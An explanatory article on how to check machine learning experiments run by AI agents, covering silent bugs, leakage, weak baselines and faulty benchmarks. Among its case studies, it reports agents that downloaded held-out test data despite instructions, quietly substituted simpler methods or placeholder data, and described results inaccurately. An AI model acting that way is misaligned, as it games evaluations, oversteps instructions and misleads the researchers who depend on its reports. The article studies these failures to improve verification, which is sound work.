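# Checking experiments run by AI agents: the skill, its methods and its limits

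## What there is to check in an experiment run by an AI agent

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Much of the research consists of experiments in which someone writes code to try an idea for a better method, runs the code and reports a number. Since 2024, AI agents have begun to do some or all of this work. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that works through a long task by itself, writing and running code and reading the output. In an agent-run experiment, the agent writes and runs the code and usually writes up the result. Checking the experiment means finding out whether the reported result is correct and whether it supports the agent's conclusion.

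A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. The training set is the collection of examples the model learns from. The test set is a separate collection that the researcher holds back until the end, to measure how well the model does on examples it has not seen. A metric is a rule for scoring the model's answers, such as the percentage that are correct. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples, so changing the seed usually changes the score slightly. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed metric, which many groups use to compare their methods.

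### One experiment, from question to claim

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, well-documented case. The team, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, submitted three papers by its agent for peer review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Humans picked which ideas and which finished runs to submit, but nobody edited the code or the text. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as arranged beforehand. The team also published the paper with marginal comments, a review of the code and a few reruns, so readers can see its faults.

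The question was whether a network can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts ("compositional generalization") if training discourages abrupt changes in its internal state. The network reads an arithmetic expression such as 3+4 one symbol at a time, and $h_t$ stands for its internal state after symbol $t$. The agent defined a penalty, the average squared change from one state to the next over an expression of $T$ symbols:

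$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

Training then minimises the ordinary prediction error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. An experiment can already go wrong at this stage, because the quantity under study may have little to do with the question. The paper does not establish that a smoother internal state makes a network more compositional, and the workshop reviewers asked for a justification.

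The agent then generated 1,000 training expressions and 200 test expressions, and described the test expressions as "not seen during training". If that is false, the model can answer from memory and the test no longer measures generalisation. Researchers call this problem leakage, which means that information from the test data, or from the answer, reaches the model before the test. The agent's code picked two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, and the data function that the team printed has no step to keep the two sets separate. With $k$ operators, only $81k$ different expressions exist. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with two operators, and about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

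Even the 57% figure is probably too low. Two operators allow 162 expressions, and a thousand random draws will miss any particular one about 0.2% of the time, so practically every test expression should also have appeared in training. Counting the distinct expressions among the 200 test items (about 115) and dividing by 200 gives 57%. If the team got its number that way, it found a real fault but understated it.

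Another kind of fault was that the code did not implement the method the paper describes. The paper's text and formula put the penalty on the "hidden state", which in an LSTM ordinarily means the running memory the network carries along the sequence. The code put the penalty on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM has processed anything. The program still ran to the end with no error message. A fault in the code that raises no error and produces a plausible but wrong number is called a silent bug. This mismatch is similar, except that the plausible numbers are results for a different method.

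Training can also introduce more mundane errors. A run can stop too early, or one method can get more tuning than its rival. Here the paper's list of settings differs from the code in small ways, including a dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random) of 0.2 where the code has 0.3. Chance also affects the results. One figure has a shaded band that the agent did not explain. The team identified it as the spread across three or four repeated runs, which is not many for telling a small effect from luck.

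The agent's metric counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value, though the paper mentions only "a tolerance". That is sensible for whole numbers but lenient for division, which the code also allows. A model that answered 4/9 instead of 1/9 would get full marks. An agent may also pick its metric for no good reason. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave a research agent called Agent Laboratory two equally valid metrics for an invented task. When the prompt listed a particular one first, the agent used only that one in all 20 runs.

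A score means little without a comparison, usually with a baseline, the existing or simpler method that the new one is supposed to beat. The comparison can mislead if the baseline is weak, or if the researcher tries many versions and reports the one that happened to do best on the test set. The workshop paper compared networks with and without the penalty and found no benefit. An appendix compared the plain network with one that had attention, a mechanism for focusing on the relevant parts of the input. The agent wrote that the two were similar, although its own figure showed the attention version at 100% accuracy, well above the plain one.

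The last step to check is the written conclusion. A conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence supports is an overclaim. One agent wrote about "neural networks" in general after testing only small recurrent networks on very short sums, and the reviewers told the authors not to generalise so far. The agent also mentioned nested expressions in the introduction, though the data contained none.

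### What a checker may have to work with

How many of these faults a person can find depends on what they are given. The workshop reviewers had only the paper. The overlap between training and test data does not appear in the two published reviews or in the team's summary of all three. The reviewers wanted more intuition, other architectures and harder tasks. A reader who checked the arithmetic might have wondered how 200 test expressions could be unseen after 1,000 training expressions like 3+4, since four operators allow only 324 different ones. But reviewers tend to accept statements like the paper's claim that the 200 were unseen.

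With the code as well, a checker can read the data function and see where the penalty really went. The third level of access is the trace, the full record of a run: commands, code versions, outputs, logs and the agent's notes. The trace is most useful for finding what the agent tried and dropped. The best result of twenty attempts can look exactly like the result of a first attempt in both the paper and the final code.

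Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leakage, misuse of metrics, and picking the best results after the fact. For each fault they assembled 200 agent-run projects, half with the fault and half without, planting the fault where it was rare. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each project had the fault. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code added, it was right 74% of the time. The share of faults it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 46% to 80%.

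Those scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, because the model tested dates from May 2025 and the prompts told it which fault to look for. The gap between the two conditions is more likely to hold for newer models. The comparison added logs and code at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a similar benefit for human reviewers, who found more planted errors in an agent's paper when they had an auditing agent to search the trace.

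In practice, checkers rarely get that far. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public record of 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Rerunning an experiment can reveal problems that reading the code does not. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, an auditing program that searches an agent's code for the parts that bear on each claim in the paper, then executes the code. Execution shows whether the code works and whether it reproduces the reported number. A reproduced number can still be wrong, because the same code with the same bug gives the same wrong answer. Yamada and colleagues reran the attention network and got 100% again. When they changed the numbers in the sums from 1–9 to 10–19, the attention network fell to 56% and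 the plain one fell from 85% to zero. Only the altered experiment showed that the original task had been too easy. Rerunning a toy network takes little compute, but a single rerun of a large model may take as much as the original work.

### Why a proof is different

Formal proofs are one part of research that a machine can check outright. Each step in a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program can confirm every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of research with verification built in.

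An empirical claim has no such chain. "This penalty does not help networks generalise" covers networks, data and seeds that nobody has tested, and no finite set of runs can prove it. The difficulty grows with the size of the model. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a review of machine learning in physics, note that nobody can feasibly prove in advance that a large model will perform as well when the data shift. Physicists have to test the model after training and state the limits within which they trust it.

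A program can do some of the checking. For example, one line of code can find test items that also appear in the training set. But someone has to think of writing that line, and an experiment has no complete list of things to check, unlike a proof, whose steps can all be listed. A program also can't check whether the formula measures the quantity the question was about.

Proof checkers leave a smaller version of the same gap. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on formally verified code, reports a test using 12 short programming tasks, each with two packages of code and proof, one sound and one with a planted defect. All 24 packages passed the proof checker. Some of the defects were specifications that demanded too little. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that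 always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would be valid. A person still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one that was wanted. Judgements of this sort make up most of the work of checking a machine learning experiment.

### The thesis and its rivals

If agents make experiments easy to run while checking stays slow, checking becomes the scarce human skill in research. Several people now argue for something close to this, though their claims differ.

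Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, has the widest scope. It argues that agents have made hypotheses and candidate solutions abundant, while refuting them remains slow and expensive. The bottleneck it describes is mainly physical, since cell lines and chemical reactions take time, and its remedies are laboratory space and automated labs. The essay notes that many people regard mathematics and computer science as exceptions because validation there can run on a computer. Machine learning experiments would also be exempt for that reason. The workshop paper gives reason to doubt that the exemption is complete, because its experiment cost almost nothing to run, yet people found its faults only by reading the code.

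*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, deals more directly with computational work. Mo defines the "verification gap" as the distance between scientific output and the ability to verify it. Science has always relied on social checks, because a colleague can be questioned and has a reputation to lose. An agent has no reputation, and its account of its own reasoning may not match what it did, so Mo wants automatic records of agents' work to replace those checks, with human attention reserved for the claims that matter most. Mo also estimates that the gap could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. That estimate deserves little weight, because Mo assumes that output in need of checking will grow as fast as the length of tasks agents can manage, which doubles every four to seven months, and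 that human capacity will stay constant.

Both of these arguments concern institutions and equipment more than the skills a researcher needs. Cory-Wright, who teaches analytics at Imperial College London, makes the clearest argument about individual skill in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. Cory-Wright argues that AI makes scientific judgement more valuable, because the scarce skill is now telling which discoveries are robust enough to trust.

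One rival view is that choosing questions matters more than checking. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and decide what to pursue next. The other rival view is that machines will take over the checking too. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) lists cases in which researchers already use language models to check work, including looking for flaws in mathematical proofs.

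## Silent bugs that leave plausible but wrong results

When most programs have a bug, they produce something that a person can recognise as wrong, such as a payroll payment of ten million pounds to a clerk. Bugs in machine learning code are harder to notice because nobody writes down the behaviour the code should produce. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, using whatever the rest of the code supplies. Suppose a bug turns half of the training images upside down. The model still learns to tell cats from dogs, but it scores 88% instead of the 91% it would have scored without the bug. Nobody knew beforehand that it should score 91%, so the 88% looks plausible and the bug goes unnoticed.

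The best-documented cases come from code that people wrote, before agents did much research.

### An average taken in the wrong order

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The training code averages the loss over a batch of texts, computes how to change the model's numbers to reduce that average (the gradient), and makes the change. Large batches need a lot of memory, so programmers often use gradient accumulation, which means processing a few texts at a time, adding up the gradients and changing the model only once at the end. Four rounds of 8 texts should have exactly the same effect as one round of 32.

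In several widely used libraries they did not, because the texts differ in length. If small batch $b$ has $n_b$ tokens with a total loss of $S_b$, and $G$ small batches make up one update, the correct average and the one that the libraries computed are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_b \frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

If one batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, the total loss is 40 + 180 = 220 over 100 tokens, so the correct mean is 2.2. Averaging the two batch means instead gives 3.0. This error also distorts the gradient, which uses the same weights. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but averaging the batch means gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long batch a weight of 1/180. A token in the short batch therefore counts nine times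 as much in training as one in the long batch.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how the company, which makes software for training language models, traced the error. The researcher Zhaofeng had found it in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth kept the total at 16 texts per update and split them into more and more small batches. The training loss rose with the number of batches. Other researchers had already seen the same effect with more precise arithmetic, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors pile up as the computer adds gradients. When Unsloth removed the division by the token count from the small batches, all the loss curves coincided, which located the fault in that division.

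The faulty loss can be too low as well as too high. If the short batch in the example had a loss of 2.0 and the long one 4.0, the correct mean would be 3.8, but the faulty one would still be 3.0. A checker who looks only for suspiciously high losses would miss this case. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, which isn't necessarily true.

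Hugging Face, the company behind the *transformers* library, responded within a day. Its *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the correction, which adds up the losses first and then divides once by the number of real tokens in the whole update. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), muellerzr, a member of the library's team, reproduced the error on a small model by comparing batches of eight with two accumulated batches of four. The two loss curves were close but not identical, and either one alone would have looked like normal training. After the correction, they agreed to about five decimal places. The same error arises when several processors share a batch, because each has only its own token count. An exact fix requires the processors to exchange counts at every update, which takes time, and muellerzr leaves that step to the user's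 judgement because the remaining difference is small.

The 2024 correction did not reach every library. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in two other training libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still unfixed in April 2026. To measure its effect, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to about 46,000 maths problems, three times with the fault and three times without it. Correcting the average raised the mean score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1, but repeated runs of the same code varied by almost a point, so the gain could be chance.

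A second bug had a much larger effect. Since September 2024, DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory, had contained a fault in the code that transfers gradients from the graphics processor to the main processor. The code transferred the gradient of the first small batch in each update and dropped the rest, so the model learned from only a fraction of its data at each update. The resulting score of 48.3 looked ordinary. Fixing this bug alone raised the score to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0, in line with the 53.8 from an independently written library.

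### Random numbers that repeat

Image models learn more from a limited set of pictures if the code randomly crops, flips or brightens each picture before each use, a technique called augmentation. Preparing the pictures takes time, so PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, lets several worker processes do it in parallel. Many programmers drew the random numbers from NumPy, a standard numerical library.

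Two random number generators that start from the same state produce the same sequence. PyTorch typically started each worker as a copy of the main program, including the state of NumPy's generator, so every worker drew the same numbers. The release notes for PyTorch 1.9 include a demonstration with two workers that handle two items each. Both workers drew 340 and then 7512, and they drew the same numbers again on the next pass through the data. In an image pipeline, four pictures would have shared two crops, and each picture would have had the same crop on every pass, which removes much of the point of augmentation. The program still runs at full speed, and the images look properly cropped to anyone who opens a few of them.

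Tanel Pärnamaa drew attention to the fault in a 2021 blog post, which the security firm Trail of Bits recounts in *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022). After making the mistake again, Pärnamaa wondered how common it was. Pärnamaa searched more than a hundred thousand public code repositories that used PyTorch and kept those that defined their own dataset and used NumPy's random number generator with parallel workers. Over 95% of them had the problem. The percentage applies only to this group, which included PyTorch's own tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The harm ranged from almost none to severe.

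It is debatable whether this was a bug. The blogger mathinking points out in *the quest for prng* that PyTorch's documentation warned that workers might return identical numbers when the code used other libraries, but the warning evidently did not help the people who needed it. Since version 1.9, PyTorch has given each worker its own NumPy seed by default, so programmers no longer have to remember to do it. The change does not correct results that people had already published.

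### Prompt formats and answer extraction

A benchmark score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and the program that extracts the answer from the model's output. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, but in 30 of those cases it writes a full sentence where the scoring program accepts only a single letter. The program marks those 30 answers wrong, so the model scores 65% instead of 80%. A competing model that writes single letters is not penalized. Two laboratories with different scoring programs can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either seeing an error message.

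Limozin and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt format may have hidden a training fault. Earlier papers used a simplified prompt for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, because it had failed to follow the full one. After training with corrected code, the same model followed the full prompt without trouble. Limozin and colleagues suspect that poor training caused the earlier difficulty and that the simpler prompt made the problem easy to ignore.

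The change of prompt also complicates their headline result for that model, a lead of 22.2 points over the best competing method. The competitor's score comes from its original paper, which used the simplified prompt, so some unknown part of the lead may come from the format. They retrained two other competing methods, which scored even lower, at 14.4 and 15.6 against 43.7 for their own method. But both used a prompt that earlier researchers had avoided because the model could not follow it, which may have lowered their scores. The only real fix is to publish the exact prompt and scoring program and use them for every model.

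### Reinforcement learning and the choices that papers leave out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Results can depend heavily on details missing from the paper, such as how the code averages the loss.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two answers. One has five tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, a mean of 2.8. The other has ten tokens, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10, a mean of 1.9. If the code averages within each answer and then across answers, the loss is 2.35, and each token in the short answer has twice the weight of a token in the long one. If the code averages all fifteen tokens together, the loss is 2.2 and every token has the same weight, so the long answer has twice the total weight of the short one.

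The arithmetic is the same as in the gradient-accumulation error, but here both rules are legitimate, and they teach the model different things. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), two runs with the same data, rewards and settings can diverge because of this one line of code, with one model drifting towards concise answers and the other learning to ramble. The common default favours longer answers, whether or not they are right.

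The averaging rule matters for what researchers conclude. The team behind one of the methods that Limozin and colleagues tested saw the model's answers grow longer during training and took this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. A length bias in the averaging would produce the same growth, so a reader has to know which rule the code used to choose between the two explanations. Even the rule's name may not be enough, because gradient accumulation can reverse the balance between short and long answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A software update can't settle this, so researchers have to state the rule and the batch settings, and use the same ones for every method they compare.

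### Faults typical of agents

Agents use the same libraries and can make all of these mistakes. They also add their own, mostly by how they respond when something fails.

Python lets a programmer wrap a line of code so that, if the line fails, the program does something else instead of stopping. Agents write such wrappers freely. The results become wrong when the wrapper replaces a failed calculation with a default value that is counted as real data. Suppose the true loss is 2.0 on each of 100 batches, but the calculation fails on 10 of them and the wrapper records a zero each time. The average loss is then 1.8, which looks like a 10% improvement. If the program had crashed instead, someone would have found the cause in minutes.

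When a download fails, an agent may generate made-up data in the expected format to keep the rest of the program running. This is a sensible way to test code, as long as real data replace the made-up data before anyone reads off a result. Otherwise, the result depends on how the agent generated the data. No method can beat guessing if the labels are random, so a good idea looks useless. Nearly any method scores close to 100% if the labels come from a simple formula.

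*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents and includes a check for this risk. The team drew 461 tasks from 51 papers at two leading conferences, removed the relevant scripts from each paper's code, and asked agents to design, write and run the experiment. A language model then read each agent's logs for forbidden shortcuts, including fake, hardcoded or placeholder data. The team discarded the runs the model flagged, then tested whether the rest would execute.

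Another language model judged whether the agent had implemented the right experiment. The team put the rate of missing essential components at 39.7%. The gap between code that runs and code that also does what the task required is better evidence of silent bugs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest at writing the code, 33.2% of the programs ran but only 14.9% both ran and fitted the task. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 15.0% and 2.9%. So more than half of the running programs with Claude, and about four in five with o3-mini, did not implement the required experiment. Both models date from early 2025, and current agents would certainly get more programs to run. The share of running programs that are wrong may have changed much less, since a program that runs gives an agent no error message to act on.

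In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) show how an agent can end up running the wrong experiment. They gave agents four research ideas to carry from hypothesis to finished paper, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. Three of the four attempts failed, and in all three the agents drifted from the planned method towards a simpler and more familiar one, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. In one attempt, the plan combined a learned model of an environment with a particular kind of tree search, but training hit a time limit with 1% of the steps done. The agent treated the slowness as an error to fix and rewrote the script around a standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. In other cases, agents switched to a "sample" or "test" mode, which runs a cut-down version of the experiment, and later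 steps used the output.

Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and people halted most of the failing runs before they became papers. In the tree-search case, the final script was a reasonable program for a different study, so a person would have had to compare it with the original plan to find the substitution. In response, Trehan and Chopra separated writing code from running it. The agent had to generate the files, then verify them and test them for errors, before starting the experiment.

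Old files cause a related fault. Suppose an agent changes the training code and starts a new run, which crashes before it saves a model. The evaluation script looks in the usual folder, finds the model from the previous run and scores it. The score is real, but it measures the old version of the method. This is more likely in long projects, because the agent has more files to confuse and is worse at keeping track of them. Trehan and Chopra found that as sessions grew longer, agents lost track of earlier decisions and finished work, and invented new settings instead of looking up the ones in the plan. A reviewer who compared file dates in the trace would spot the stale model.

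A short check in the code would stop many of these errors. For example, the program could halt if the data file is empty or the model is older than the current run. Language models often leave such checks out. According to Mo, Tambon and colleagues found in 2025 that 35% of the code language models wrote was less robust than code by people, and that missing conditional checks caused over 90% of the weaknesses.

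### Why welcome errors survive

Researchers look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. If a new method scores ten points below expectation, its inventor suspects the code and checks it, but if it scores ten points above, the inventor is pleased and starts writing the paper. Each reaction is reasonable on its own, since a bad score is evidence that something has gone wrong. Together, they make bugs that lower scores more likely to be found than bugs that raise them.

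Checking disappointing results more often than pleasing ones can strongly bias which bugs survive. Suppose 100 experiments each contain a silent bug. In 50 the bug improves the new method's results, and in the other 50 it worsens them. The researchers investigate 80% of the disappointing results and 20% of the pleasing ones, and they find the bug whenever they look. They miss 10 of the bugs that worsen results and 40 of the bugs that improve them. So 80% of the bugs that reach publication make the new method look better, even though the bugs were evenly split at the start.

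Two of the cases above fit this pattern. The team behind *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented language model, noticed early on that models trained with its own code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the gap to the faulty loss average. The DeepSpeed bug instead made several groups' new methods appear to beat the existing one. The new methods blend training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, while the standard recipe does one after the other. The groups had built their methods in a library without the bug, but at least some of the comparison models came from libraries that had it, so the bug weakened only the standard recipe.

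After Limozin and colleagues corrected the code, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on maths benchmarks, ahead of the best blended method at 53.2. That method's apparent advantage had come from a badly tuned comparison, not from the bug, and it still led 62.5 to 59.9 on questions outside mathematics. Limozin and colleagues were also defending a surprising result, so the same suspicion applies to them. Their rerun of one rival, LUFFY, scored 46.3, below the 50.1 its inventors had reported. Their conclusion does not depend on that rerun, because 57.0 also beats 50.1.

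The earlier groups may have checked less carefully because they liked their results, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Limozin and colleagues also note that the DeepSpeed bug is hard to detect without comparing training libraries. Still, a group whose own method had scored five points too low would have had a strong reason to make that comparison.

An agent debugs mainly in response to error messages and failed runs, so it is unlikely to look for a bug that only improves the score. In the tree-search case the agent did respond to a problem, but its fix removed the symptom in a way that meant the code no longer ran the intended experiment. The person who receives the result sees a finished run and a good score, but not the small anomalies that might have made them suspicious if they had run the experiment themselves. A checker can correct for some of this by searching for bugs in a welcome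 result as thoroughly as in a disappointing one, including by running the tests with known outcomes that a later section describes.

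## Leaked test data, weak baselines and faulty benchmarks

A program can work as its author intended and still measure the wrong thing. One medical study used a model to predict which patients had high blood pressure, and the model's inputs included the drugs each patient took, even those for high blood pressure. A model can score very well on that task by identifying patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed, but a clinic needs predictions for people without a diagnosis. Neither searching for bugs nor rerunning the program would reveal this problem.

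Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite the study as an example of leakage. They define leakage to include test examples that turn up in the training set and any other misleading link between the model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how the researcher collected, sampled or prepared the data. Such a link helps the model on the test set but doesn't exist in the situations the conclusion is about, so the score is usually too high.

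### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds of leakage. Four are failures to keep the training and test data apart. The researcher may have no test set at all, or the data may contain duplicates that end up in both sets. Information can also leak while the researcher prepares the data. For example, researchers often copy rare cases to balance a data set. If someone makes ten copies of each rare case and then puts a random fifth of the data in the test set, practically every rare test case will have a copy in the training set.

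Choosing the model's inputs before splitting the data does similar damage. Suppose 50 people each have 5,000 yes-or-no measurements, each a coin flip unrelated to whether the person is ill. By luck, about 16 of the measurements will match the illness in at least 35 of the 50 people. If the researcher picks those 16 using all 50 people, and only then sets ten people aside as a test set, each chosen measurement will match the illness in about 70% of the test set, though the true figure for new people is 50%.

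Kapoor and Narayanan treat inputs that the model should not have, like the blood-pressure drugs, as a separate kind of leakage. They do not subdivide it, because only someone who knows the field can tell which inputs are legitimate. The same drug records would be legitimate inputs for predicting which diagnosed patients will have a stroke.

In the remaining three kinds, the test set differs from the situations the claim covers. A forecasting model may have trained on data from after the test period. Training and test examples may be related, as in a study of tissue images that made a claim about new patients but put different images of the same patients in both sets. Or the test set may be a biased sample. One study of autism prediction left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

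Kapoor and Narayanan count biased sampling as leakage because it has the same cause as other leakage and inflates scores in the same way. Earlier writers did not, and including it does stretch the usual meaning of the word. Biased sampling is also harder to check for. A program can search for duplicates without knowing what the experiment is for, but a checker has to read the claim to judge whether the sample suits it. For example, training and testing a pneumonia model on images from one hospital is a fair test if the claim is about that hospital, but not if it is about hospitals in general.

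Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had faults. These counts come from reviews that found problems, so they can't show what share of all papers have leakage. They are also probably too low for the fields they cover, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

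### The civil-war papers

Political scientists have long studied the causes of civil war with logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted factors such as national income and turns the total into a probability. More recently, several papers reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), predicted civil wars far better, in some cases almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on civil war prediction that kept separate training and test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. Those four, all published in leading journals, were also the only ones with errors.

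Most of the leakage came from the way missing data were filled in. Country records have many gaps, which researchers fill with estimates calculated from the rest of the table. One paper filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a data set with the gaps already filled. If the table includes the column that records whether war broke out, these estimates can leak information about the answer into the test set. The fourth paper used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

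After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four cases. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had helped both kinds of model, but it had helped the complex ones more. On the Princeton University site, Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

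Logistic regression may not have been the right baseline. The blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), apparently about an early version of the study, reports that the corrected complex models also failed to beat a one-line rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before and peace everywhere else.

### Agents that downloaded the answers

Careless preparation caused most of the leaks in the civil-war papers. An agent with internet access can also fetch the test data. Agents did this twice in the *DiscoveryAgent* experiments, both times with ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations change what a protein does. The team gave each agent about 555,000 measured mutations to learn from and held back about 141,000 others to test the final models, but anyone can download the held-back measurements from the public collection.

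Kosmos, a commercial research agent, retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet during its run, and the team left it out of the comparison. The team's own agent, in a run without human direction, also downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. An auditing agent found the download by tracing the source of some stored predictions. The team restored the state saved at the end of the fifth round, blocked web addresses, isolated the file system and reran the later rounds. The resulting model ranked third of 113 methods. Confidence in that ranking depends on the team's later audits, which found no further access to test data.

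The instruction alone did not keep the agent away from the data, so the team needed a technical barrier. Such a barrier is harder to build around an agent like Kosmos, which the team could use only through its maker's website. The trace also mattered, because a checker reading only the final code would probably have seen a program loading a file of predictions, which is normal in this field.

Leakage can also arise because two data sets share a source. The same team built a new sample to test models that estimate the distance of galaxies, using the sky surveys it had used before. Of the test galaxies, 26.7% had already appeared in the data on which the agent developed its methods. The team disclosed the overlap, removed those galaxies and found that the models still ranked in the same order. If the data are available, a checker who suspects a leak can likewise remove the shared examples and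 compare the models again to see how much the leak mattered.

### Weak baselines

A new method can also look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. The DeepSpeed bug described earlier weakened a baseline by accident, without any test data leaking. More often, the baseline is weak because of how the researcher chose or ran it.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined claims that neural networks solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. A standard method typically divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in each cell, one time step after another. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so the speed of a standard method means little without a stated accuracy.

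Many papers timed the standard method on the fine grid that had produced the training data, then compared that time with the time taken by a less accurate network. Coarsening a two-dimensional grid from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8 leaves one cell in 64 and typically allows time steps eight times as long, so the standard method runs about 500 times faster without any machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, by the papers' reasoning, the standard method on a coarse grid could count as far faster than the same method on a fine grid. They propose comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and using a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question.

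Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, 14 made a fair comparison, and 2 were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim made these judgements themselves, about their own field, and their search ended in April 2023. Better evidence comes from ten of the comparisons, which they redid with a stronger baseline. The standard method did better in seven of them. One network reported to be 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. In the most cited article, the network's speed advantage shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

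Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, which is a reason to check the largest gains most carefully. Three articles named a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later in the text, so anyone who read only the abstract would have been misled. McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of the problem to a lack of expertise. Even specialists find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest on a given equation, and an agent choosing a baseline faces the same difficulty.

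Sometimes the baseline is the same model before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Some had reported that a model reasoned better after training on a single example, or with random rewards. Most of the seven reported a score for the untrained model that was well below the one published by its developer, Qwen, or below the results of standardised evaluations.

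Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of maths problems, but the scoring program misses many of its correct answers and records 50%. Almost any training that leads the model to write its answers in the form the program expects could raise the recorded score to 68%. A paper would then report a gain of 18 points, although the untrained model would have scored 70%, more than the trained one, if it had been scored correctly.

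*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a version of the same analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that in several of the papers the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated original model. It argues that better prompts, better answer extraction and the recommended sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without any training.

Qwen has an incentive to publish high scores, so a gap from its figures would prove little by itself. The standardised evaluations are stronger evidence. The analysis still doesn't show whether the training methods work, because a mismeasured starting point hides both gains and losses. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same family of claims and, in its subtitle, attributes the conflicting conclusions to the match between model and task.

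### Faulty benchmarks

A fair comparison on untouched data can still mislead if the benchmark is poor. Seven of the 22 reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected found problems in work that used standard data sets, which researchers tend to trust. Often, researchers in the field had never agreed on how to split the data or which metric to use.

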